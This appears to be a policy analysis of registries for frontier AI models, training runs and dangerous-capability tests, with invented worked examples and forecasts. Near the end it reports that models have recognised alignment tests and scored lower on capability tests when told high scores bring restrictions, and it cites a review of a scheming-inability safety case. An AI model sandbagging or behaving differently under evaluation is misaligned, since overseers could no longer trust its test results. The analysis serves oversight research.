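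Charnock and colleagues want developers to report how independently these models work, what share of internal computing they use, and what share of their changes to training code a human expert reviews. They also want developers to report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They say California's law and the EU's code both touch on internal use but don't specify what developers should disclose about it.

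A registry could require a filing when a company first uses a model internally, but that date is ambiguous because a few researchers may try an early version weeks before the rest of the staff get access. Reported dates will probably cluster around the wider internal launch (about 60% confidence). This prediction would be wrong if access logs showed that most reported dates fell within two weeks of the first employee's use.

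### Modified versions

Developers change their models constantly. McKernon and colleagues noted that the name GPT-3 covered at least 50 models, so they propose letting a developer register a family of models, with full details for only the most capable members and just a name for each of the others. A new version would need a full filing if it exceeded the previous most capable one by 20% in size, computation or training data, or by a similar margin on a test of dangerous abilities.

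The 20% rule has a loophole if developers compare each version only with the one before. A developer could release four versions in a row, each 19% larger than the last, and the fourth would be about twice the size of the original (1.19⁴ ≈ 2.0) without triggering a full filing. Measuring growth from the last full filing would close the loophole.

Improved training methods are harder for a registry to handle. McKernon and colleagues would make developers start a new model family after two years, because a later model can be much more capable at the same size. But the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months, so two years of progress is equivalent to a six- to eightfold increase in computation. The registry would have to rely on test scores to detect gains that the size limits missed, and McKernon and colleagues acknowledged that reliable tests of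 this kind did not yet exist.

Developers would also have an incentive to put every model in one family. The 2024 design discourages this because every member would have to meet the strictest requirement that applied to any of them. But that rule also gives a developer a reason to put its riskiest model in a separate family, so that the extra duties would not apply to its other models.

It's less clear who should file when another company downloads a model and retrains it. The second company may have used very little computation, and the original developer may never hear about the change. This is one more reason to expect most scope disputes to concern modified versions. An early dispute of this kind arose when OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

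### A registry of training runs

A registry of runs would work more like a trial registry. The developer would file its plan before starting and report the actual number of operations when the run ended, so officials could compare the outcome with a dated plan.

A ban on using unregistered models would do little to get training runs registered, because nobody buys a training run. Legislators could link the two registries by barring a model from registration unless its developer had filed the training run in advance. Medical journals made a similar threat to researchers in 2004, and trial registrations rose sharply. However, this rule would give no incentive to file to a developer that never meant to release its model.

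| Forecast | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers file at least 90% of the runs behind released models but under half of the runs that lead to no release | 65% | An audit finds a lower rate for released models, or a rate of at least half for the rest |
| Fewer than 60% of filings arrive before the run starts | 65% | At least 60% do |
| In at least a third of filings, the final size is more than double or less than half the plan | 55% | Fewer than a third miss by that much |
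| Most scope disputes concern which computing jobs belong to one run | 80% | Most concern something else, such as which company is the developer |

Late filing is likely even from willing developers. Researchers registered fewer than half of the 2018 trials that could be checked on time, although they usually know months ahead that they will run a trial. An AI developer may have less warning, because it may start a small experiment, like the result and extend it past the threshold. McKernon and colleagues expected early estimates of computation to be unreliable, since developers don't yet know how much tuning the model will need later.

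Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^24 operations for a model's first stage of training, 3 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, and 2 × 10^24 to have an older model write practice problems for the new one. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, just above the European threshold. If the practice problems don't count, the total is 9 × 10^24, and the developer does not have to report the model. Failed attempts and restarts after a crash raise similar questions.

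Dean and Larsen had the same difficulty with their plan for logging computing jobs. They found it hard to crisply define work that improves a model's capabilities and expected many edge cases.

### Cloud companies as counterparties

When a developer rents computers, the cloud company knows who the customer is, how many chips the customer used, of what type, and for how long. It may not know what the customer computed, but it can estimate the most operations the customer could have performed by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran and the speed of each chip. Real training performs fewer operations because chips spend time waiting for data.

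In this invented example, each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and typically runs at 40% of that speed. Developers must file every run above 10^25 operations. Cloud companies must report any customer whose rented chips would reach that figure at 40% of full speed. All sizes are in units of 10^25 operations.

| Run | True size | Developer's filing | Cloud company's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
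| A: 20,000 rented chips for 60 days | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| B: 30,000 rented chips for 50 days | 5.0 | 1.5 | 5.2 |
| C: 10,000 rented chips for 40 days | 1.4 | None | 1.4 |
| D: the developer's own data centre | 5.0 | 5.0 | None |
| E: the developer's own data centre | 3.0 | None | None |
| F: split equally between two cloud companies | 1.4 | None | None, because each half is about 0.7 |

The cloud reports expose run C, which the developer never filed, and raise a question about run B. The developer may have understated run B, or it may have used most of the rented chips to serve customers. The cloud company can't tell which, so officials would have to ask for the job logs.

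Half of the runs that appear on both lists match. Developers filed three of the six runs, so the true reporting rate is 50%. But officials know of only four runs, so they would calculate 75%.

Statisticians can estimate a total from two incomplete lists, including what both miss, by multiplying the lengths of the lists and dividing by the overlap. Here that gives 3 × 3 ÷ 2, or 4.5 runs. This estimate is too low because the method assumes that every run could appear on both lists, and a run in the developer's own data centre can't appear in a cloud company's report.

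Early match rates would probably be poor. Most arms entries that could be checked failed to match even with a 25% tolerance for numbers, and tanks are easier to count than computing operations. With the same tolerance, fewer than 60% of training runs on rented compute will probably match in the first year (70% confidence).

### Runs that cloud reports would miss

Officials could catch split training runs by requiring cloud companies to report smaller amounts of computing, such as 10^24 operations, and adding up each customer's total. This would fail if the developer rented through subsidiaries under different names, unless cloud companies had to identify the ultimate owner. Banks already have to make these checks on their customers, and McKernon and colleagues cite the bank rules as a precedent for the registry.

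Company-owned data centres are a bigger problem because the largest developers can afford them. The chip seller is a possible counterparty, since it knows how many chips it delivered. A company that bought 100,000 of the chips in the example could perform about 3 × 10^27 operations in a year at full speed. That is enough for hundreds of runs at the European threshold, so officials could use the sales figure to decide whom to question but not to determine what the company trained. Google also designs its own chips, which may have no outside seller.

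Some cloud companies develop models or own shares in developers, so they may also prefer not to disclose some information. When a developer and its cloud company both prefer this, both can leave the information out, as Russia and Belarus did with their tanks.

For company-owned chips, the best remaining check is an auditor with access to the computers. Dean and Larsen's plan would have an independent auditor verify each company's log of users, chip types and hours. They argue that their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. A company could still hide a large run within that error. If it applied to all the computing on the 100,000-chip cluster, 6% of a year's operations at full speed would be nearly 2 × 10^26, more than California's threshold.

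Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and to let them report incidents. Such evaluators could check a developer's filing on a training run if the developer agreed. Officials would still need a way to check developers that didn't give outside evaluators access.

Cloud reports would also stay within one country unless governments shared them. McKernon and colleagues proposed national registries with compatible forms, and suggested that governments could recognise each other's registrations. Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 may be a chance to negotiate something similar. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering,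 among other things, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. A duty to disclose risks would not by itself produce a list of models or training runs, so negotiators would have to add one.

### Can an agency run it?

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha and colleagues, questions whether government agencies have the technical and institutional capacity for registration and similar schemes. The number of filings should be manageable. If 20 developers each registered ten models a year and updated each registration twice, an office would receive 600 filings, which three full-time staff could read if each filing took a day.

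Understanding disclosures is harder than collecting them. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection missed most of the potential problems that state auditors found in the same hiring audits. An office that can't judge an architecture description gains little by collecting it. Hadfield and colleagues expect a registry to build expertise inside government, and it might. But the FDA has handled trial results for years and still has to check by hand which trials the law covers.

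The capacity objection is therefore a good argument for a short form. Staff can divide the reported operations by the chip-hours and see whether the result exceeds the chips' top speed, without understanding the model. They can also compare a filing date with a cloud company's invoice. Checks like these favour a registry of runs, whose main fields are dates and quantities, over one that relies on technical descriptions.

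### Trade secrets, cost and licensing

Developers have real secrets to protect. Charnock and colleagues note that even the existence of a new training run, well before release, is sensitive business information. But some companies have decided that they can accept some of the harm from disclosure. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's computation figure would hurt the company competitively. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki saying the same of OpenAI's loss data and judging that shared safety measures mattered more.

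Confidential filing answers most of this objection, but it keeps the public from seeing what companies file. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The researchers had still seen that evidence, and a confidential registry might likewise receive details that no company would publish.

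A government database of every planned training run would also be a tempting target for spies, which is another reason to keep the form short. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving some information to regulators first and publishing it after a short delay. In the meantime, the office could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each filing, a short code calculated from the text. The code wouldn't disclose the contents, but anyone could use it later to check that the developer hadn't rewritten them.

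Sacks argues that a low threshold would burden start-ups and favour rich laboratories. In an October post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that a draft bill he attributed to Anthropic would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". For registration alone, the burden looks small. With the chips in the example, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and a company that can afford that can also afford the paperwork. His argument is stronger for the future, since a fixed threshold will reach smaller companies as chips get cheaper, and for bills that attach expensive safety duties to the same threshold.

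Others may suspect that registration will lead to licensing, and the proposals give them reason to. McKernon and colleagues reject licensing for now, because nobody yet knows which safety standards to require, but they say that a registry could later help governments enforce licences. Hadfield and colleagues call registration an important foundational step towards licensing where the public sees a need.

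The registry is already a licence if officials can hold up a model after its developer has filed a complete form. China's regulators can hold up a service until they are satisfied with its filing. Officials would have no such power if a developer could release its model as soon as it had completed the form. Under the ban on unregistered models, any delay in issuing a registration would keep the model off the market. A law could prevent such delays by registering complete filings automatically and allowing removal only for false statements, after a hearing.

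## What the record predicts for a registry of dangerous-capability evaluations

Cloud companies' records might expose an unregistered training run, but they would rarely reveal an unregistered dangerous-capability test because the test is much smaller. No AI law in force appears to require developers to list such tests in advance. Several research groups have designed parts of a registry that would require this, mostly borrowing from medicine.

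### What developers would record

The closest equivalent to a trial registration is the protocol that Carro, Burnell and colleagues set out in *PREP-Eval v1.0*. Before running pilots and then collecting the full data, testers submit the test's purpose, method and planned analysis to a repository that timestamps them. Their final report must explain every departure from the plan.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes a similar entry for tests in which people or programs attack a model to make it misbehave. Before deciding whether to release the model, the developer would register the harms it will test for, the rarest failure the test should be able to detect, how it will choose the attacks, and the criteria for its decision.

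Other proposals cover the report that follows a test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Under these criteria, a report should name the exact model version and the active safeguards, and give the margin of error and the scores of human experts. It should also describe the elicitation, meaning testers' efforts to draw out the model's best performance with better prompts, better tools or more computing time. Under one criterion, the report should state what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion and whether the developer fixed this in advance.

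STREAM covers only benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group, found that benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A registry would need other forms for the remaining tests, such as trials that measure how much a model helps novices.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) has already combined 101,955 test results for 5,816 models from 30 organisations in a public database. Most of the results come from ordinary benchmarks. The database has a field for a link to a preregistered plan, and it is empty for every benchmark. The database's sources may not record every plan, but preregistration is clearly rare.

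### One filing from start to finish

In this invented case, a developer registers a test of whether its new model could help someone with virology laboratory work. The developer sets the threshold at 40%, the average score of human experts, and promises extra safeguards if the model reaches it.

| Field | Plan registered on 1 March | Report filed on 28 April |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version of 1 March, without safeguards | "The model", which the developer released on 14 April |
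| Test | 200 questions, each with several correct options to find | The same |
| Prompting effort | Five prompt designs, web search, ten attempts per question | Five prompt designs |
| Measure | Score under the best of the five designs | Average score over the five designs |
| Threshold | 40% | 40% |
| Result | Due on the day of release | 38%, "below expert level" |

The five designs scored 33%, 36%, 38%, 40% and 43%. The model scored 43% under the registered measure and needed the extra safeguards. Every number in the report is true, but the report used a different measure, under which the model scored 38% and didn't need them.

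The trial record also predicts trouble at several earlier points. In February, the developer's staff tried a chemistry test, found that the model did well, and never registered the test. No reader of the registry could detect this omission. The staff had also run a pilot of the virology test on 20 February, so the March registration was late, as were the registrations of more than half of the 2018 trials whose dates researchers could check. The result arrived two weeks after release, a shorter delay than Google's with its Gemini 2.5 Pro report.

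The report then omits the web search and the number of attempts, so nobody can tell whether the developer tried as hard as it had planned. Merck's "investigational drug" entries were vague in the same convenient way. The switch from best score to average is equivalent to outcome switching, and readers can detect it only by comparing the two columns.

With only 200 questions, an honest report would give 43% with a margin of error of about seven points, so the model's true score could be on either side of the threshold. Registering the rule in advance matters most in this situation, because the developer has already said what it will do with a score of 43%.

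A drug company usually hopes its trial will find an effect, so a careless trial tends to hurt the company. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI researchers, too, may publish only their positive results. But a developer testing for dangerous capabilities doesn't want a positive result, so a careless test helps it. The developer may be able to avoid a positive result by prompting the model badly, without switching measures.

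### What published reports leave out

Developers don't yet register plans, so nobody can count how often they depart from those plans. But researchers have checked how much of the information in the invented filing appears in real reports.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM criteria to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed of spring 2025. On each report's best-documented test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Claude report 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19. Seven criteria went unmet in all three reports, including a full account of elicitation and a concrete statement of what would have changed the conclusion.

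One omission hid the improvement of OpenAI's o3 over its predecessor, o1. OpenAI reported that both models scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols, but it had used a version with one correct answer per question. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran the harder version that it recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

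Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

Reports also rarely link a result to the product people use. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. Seven published numerical safety results, but only Anthropic named the fixed version it had tested, and no company gave outsiders a way to confirm that the version on sale was the same. Even Anthropic sometimes reported the highest score from several internal versions, which is a cautious way to estimate danger but means the score may come from a version that isn't for sale.

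Safeguards cause a similar confusion, because a model that refuses to answer scores zero whether or not it could have answered correctly. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that companies rarely tested models both with and without safeguards, although OpenAI had done so for o1. Meta publicly reported its chemical, biological and nuclear tests on Llama 3.1 in a single sentence, which said that it had found no meaningful help for malicious users.

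Thresholds usually come from a company's safety framework, which the company can rewrite. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of these frameworks. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. In 64% of material changes, the company's account of the revision did not fully identify what had changed, although this falls to 30% if a vague mention counts as identifying the change. Companies were more often silent about weakening a commitment (70%) than about strengthening one (52%). An AI system did most of the coding and Zhu was the only human coder, so the direction of these results is more reliable than the exact figures.

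Some thresholds may also be disappearing. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's 2026 policy puts less emphasis on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on an overall judgement of risk. This may be a better way to assess risk, since one score seldom shows how risky a model is, but it would leave a registry with little to compare.

Conclusions can also go further than the data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 novices spent five hours planning a dangerous laboratory project with the help of either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and the report concludes that neither model gives novices material help. If each model had ten users, the trial could reliably detect only a very large gap, of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. And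 because every participant had an AI model, comparing the groups can't show how much either model helped.

Even so, Beam's report would be more useful to a registry than most. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) found that one of seven companies had reported any trial of this kind.

There are signs that disclosure is improving. Reed and colleagues thought reports were becoming more detailed over time. Anthropic has published corrections to scores in its Claude Opus 4.6 system card, even when they changed a result by only a quarter of a percentage point. Developers also report some unwelcome findings. According to *BioTIER* (2026), Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 because its tests suggested the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons.

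### Where trials are a poor guide

A clinical trial takes months or years and leaves traces with hospitals, ethics boards and patients, whereas a developer can repeat an AI test in an afternoon. If a model is close enough to the threshold to have an even chance of scoring below it on each of five independent versions of a test, it has a 97% chance of scoring below it on at least one (1 − 0.5⁵). The developer could then register that version and run it again.

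SecureBio ran its virology test at least ten times on a pre-release OpenAI model and reported a score of 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3 points. Repeating an identical test therefore changes the score little, but changing the answer format moved o3's score by 15 points. A registry should be less concerned about repeated runs than about pilots that show a developer which format, prompts or tools give a low score.

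Models also change between test and release, whereas a drug is meant to stay the same. Abraham and Bucknall found that one DeepSeek product name had been used for ten successive releases over nineteen months. Companies also change the tests. OpenAI warns that scores in its older system cards are generally not comparable with its latest ones because graders, datasets and policies have changed. A registry that only listed scores by date would therefore show trends that aren't real.

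A more troubling problem for any registry is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites several deployed models that have recognised tests, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reasoned unprompted about being in an alignment test. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models in some experiments scored lower on capability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. A developer could therefore register its plan on time, follow it exactly, report everything and still unknowingly file a false result. None of the older registries has had to deal with this. The registry form could at least ask whether testers found signs in the model's reasoning that it recognised the test, but a report of no signs would be weak reassurance.

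Finally, some results are dangerous to publish. The forum post *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* points out that even a registered experiment without a published result can reveal information. If a developer registered tests on six laboratory tasks and published results for five, a reader could guess that the model had been most useful on the sixth. The post also notes that this objection may be too broad, since it counts against any clear map of the research.

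### Forecasts

These forecasts assume a law that requires frontier developers to register each dangerous-capability test before running it and to file the result by the day of release. They also assume that auditors with access to the developers' computer logs count the results after two years.

| Forecast | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers file results for at least 90% of the tests they register | 75% | They file fewer |
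| At more than half of developers, auditors find completed tests that nobody registered | 80% | They find them at half or fewer |
| Fewer than half of registrations come before the first run of that test on that model | 65% | At least half do |
| At least a quarter of reports change the measure, threshold or prompting effort without saying so | 70% | Fewer than a quarter do |
| At least two-thirds of those changes make the model look safer | 60% | Fewer than two-thirds do |
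| Outside experts could repeat the test from the filing in fewer than a quarter of cases | 80% | They could in at least a quarter |
| When outsiders repeat a test on the same version, scores differ by more than five points in at least a third of cases | 65% | They differ that much less often |

The first two forecasts are consistent. Developers will probably report results that outsiders can see are due, as the largest drug companies did in Europe. But the easiest way to avoid reporting an awkward result is to leave the test off the registry, and a busy team will also forget to register small experiments.

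The forecast of late registration is close to the record for trials. Frontier developers are better organised than the average university, which should help them register on time, but pilots are easy to run, which makes late registration more likely. If the law let staff try out a test on an older model first, the rate of early registration would probably rise above half.

The closest figure for undisclosed changes is 35%, the share of properly registered 2024 trials that had a substantive discrepancy in the primary outcome. AI developers could do better because they would know that they would be audited, or worse because they would have more fields to get wrong, such as elicitation, which has no equivalent in a trial entry. The direction of the changes is less certain. Half of the trial studies that checked found that outcome switches favoured a significant result, and Zhu's finding on weakened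 commitments suggests a similar pattern, but a developer selling cybersecurity tools may want a high score.

The last two forecasts rest on Reuel and colleagues' database. It includes 180 combinations of model and benchmark for which both the developer and an outsider reported a result. The developers' reports gave none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders' gave about 17% of them. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Different settings probably explain many of these differences, so a registry that recorded the settings should have fewer gaps between scores.

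### Registering before the test

Preregistration would help most with measures that are changed after the plan is registered. *IatroBench* (2026), which tests whether models withhold medical information, includes a table comparing its registered plan with what its researchers did. The table shows that they changed how they scored empty answers, and that under the registered method the result for GPT-5.2, one of the six models, would not have been statistically significant. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) also discloses a change to its main statistical method. Academics volunteered this information in both cases. A company with a release at stake might be less forthcoming, but the dated plan would still let someone else find the change.

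Preregistration also makes it harder to excuse unregistered work as an accident. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes this argument for a related scheme, in which researchers would submit plans for restricted AI research to a verification authority. The argument would also apply to an unregistered biological test, provided somebody finds out about it.

To make that more likely, an outside body could keep the questions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends this to stop developers from training on the test. If a developer also had to request the questions for each run, the body would be a counterparty with its own count of pilots. The developer could still practise on similar questions of its own.

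A reporting schedule would help with tests that developers never register. The law could name a minimum set of tests and require results for every released model. For models in internal use, it could require results every 90 days, the interval Charnock and colleagues suggest for reporting scores. A missing result would then be as visible as a missing arms report. Developers would still choose whether to look for dangers that the required tests don't cover.

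### Filing with a confidential regulator

The obvious way to handle hazardous results is to file them confidentially. Bowen and colleagues want companies to give approved government bodies the results of evaluations run with and without safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer leave sensitive details out of its public report if an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, saw them and confirmed this in the report.

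Europe already has part of this. Signatories of the Code of Practice must send the AI Office a safety report before a model goes on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. The Code also requires them to use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what likely misusers could do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The AI Office could ask for the registered plan and the logs along with the report, which would probably be the cheapest way to start a registry.

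But secrecy would shut out volunteers like those who compared trial papers with registry entries, so a regulator would have to employ experts to do the same work. As a compromise, the registry could publish only the existence of each filing, the date, whether the result arrived, and a broad heading such as "biology". Outsiders could then calculate reporting and on-time rates, but they couldn't check whether the results were accurate.

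### Reports by outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can supply the counterparty report that trial registries lack. SecureBio's report on the OpenAI model gives the score, the margin of error, the number of refusals and a comparison with human experts, which is most of what the invented filing should have contained. METR also published evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

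Outsiders can also judge whether a set of tests supports the developer's conclusion. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities needed to deceive its overseers. The reviewers judged that eleven tests of the model's awareness of its own situation, which a registry would have counted as eleven filed results, amounted to about three distinct tests.

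But outsiders usually need the developer's permission to test a model. Six of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest. Bowen and colleagues found that outsiders mostly tested models with the safeguards on, possibly because they couldn't get any other version. Such tests can show how well the safeguards work, but not what the model could do without them.

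The European Code requires signatories to use independent evaluators. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an online encyclopedia article, a company is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator. Both exceptions are reasonable, but they let the developer judge first whether it needs an outside test. The AI Office could limit the second exception by keeping its own list of qualified evaluators and requiring any company that claims it couldn't find one to say which it had asked.
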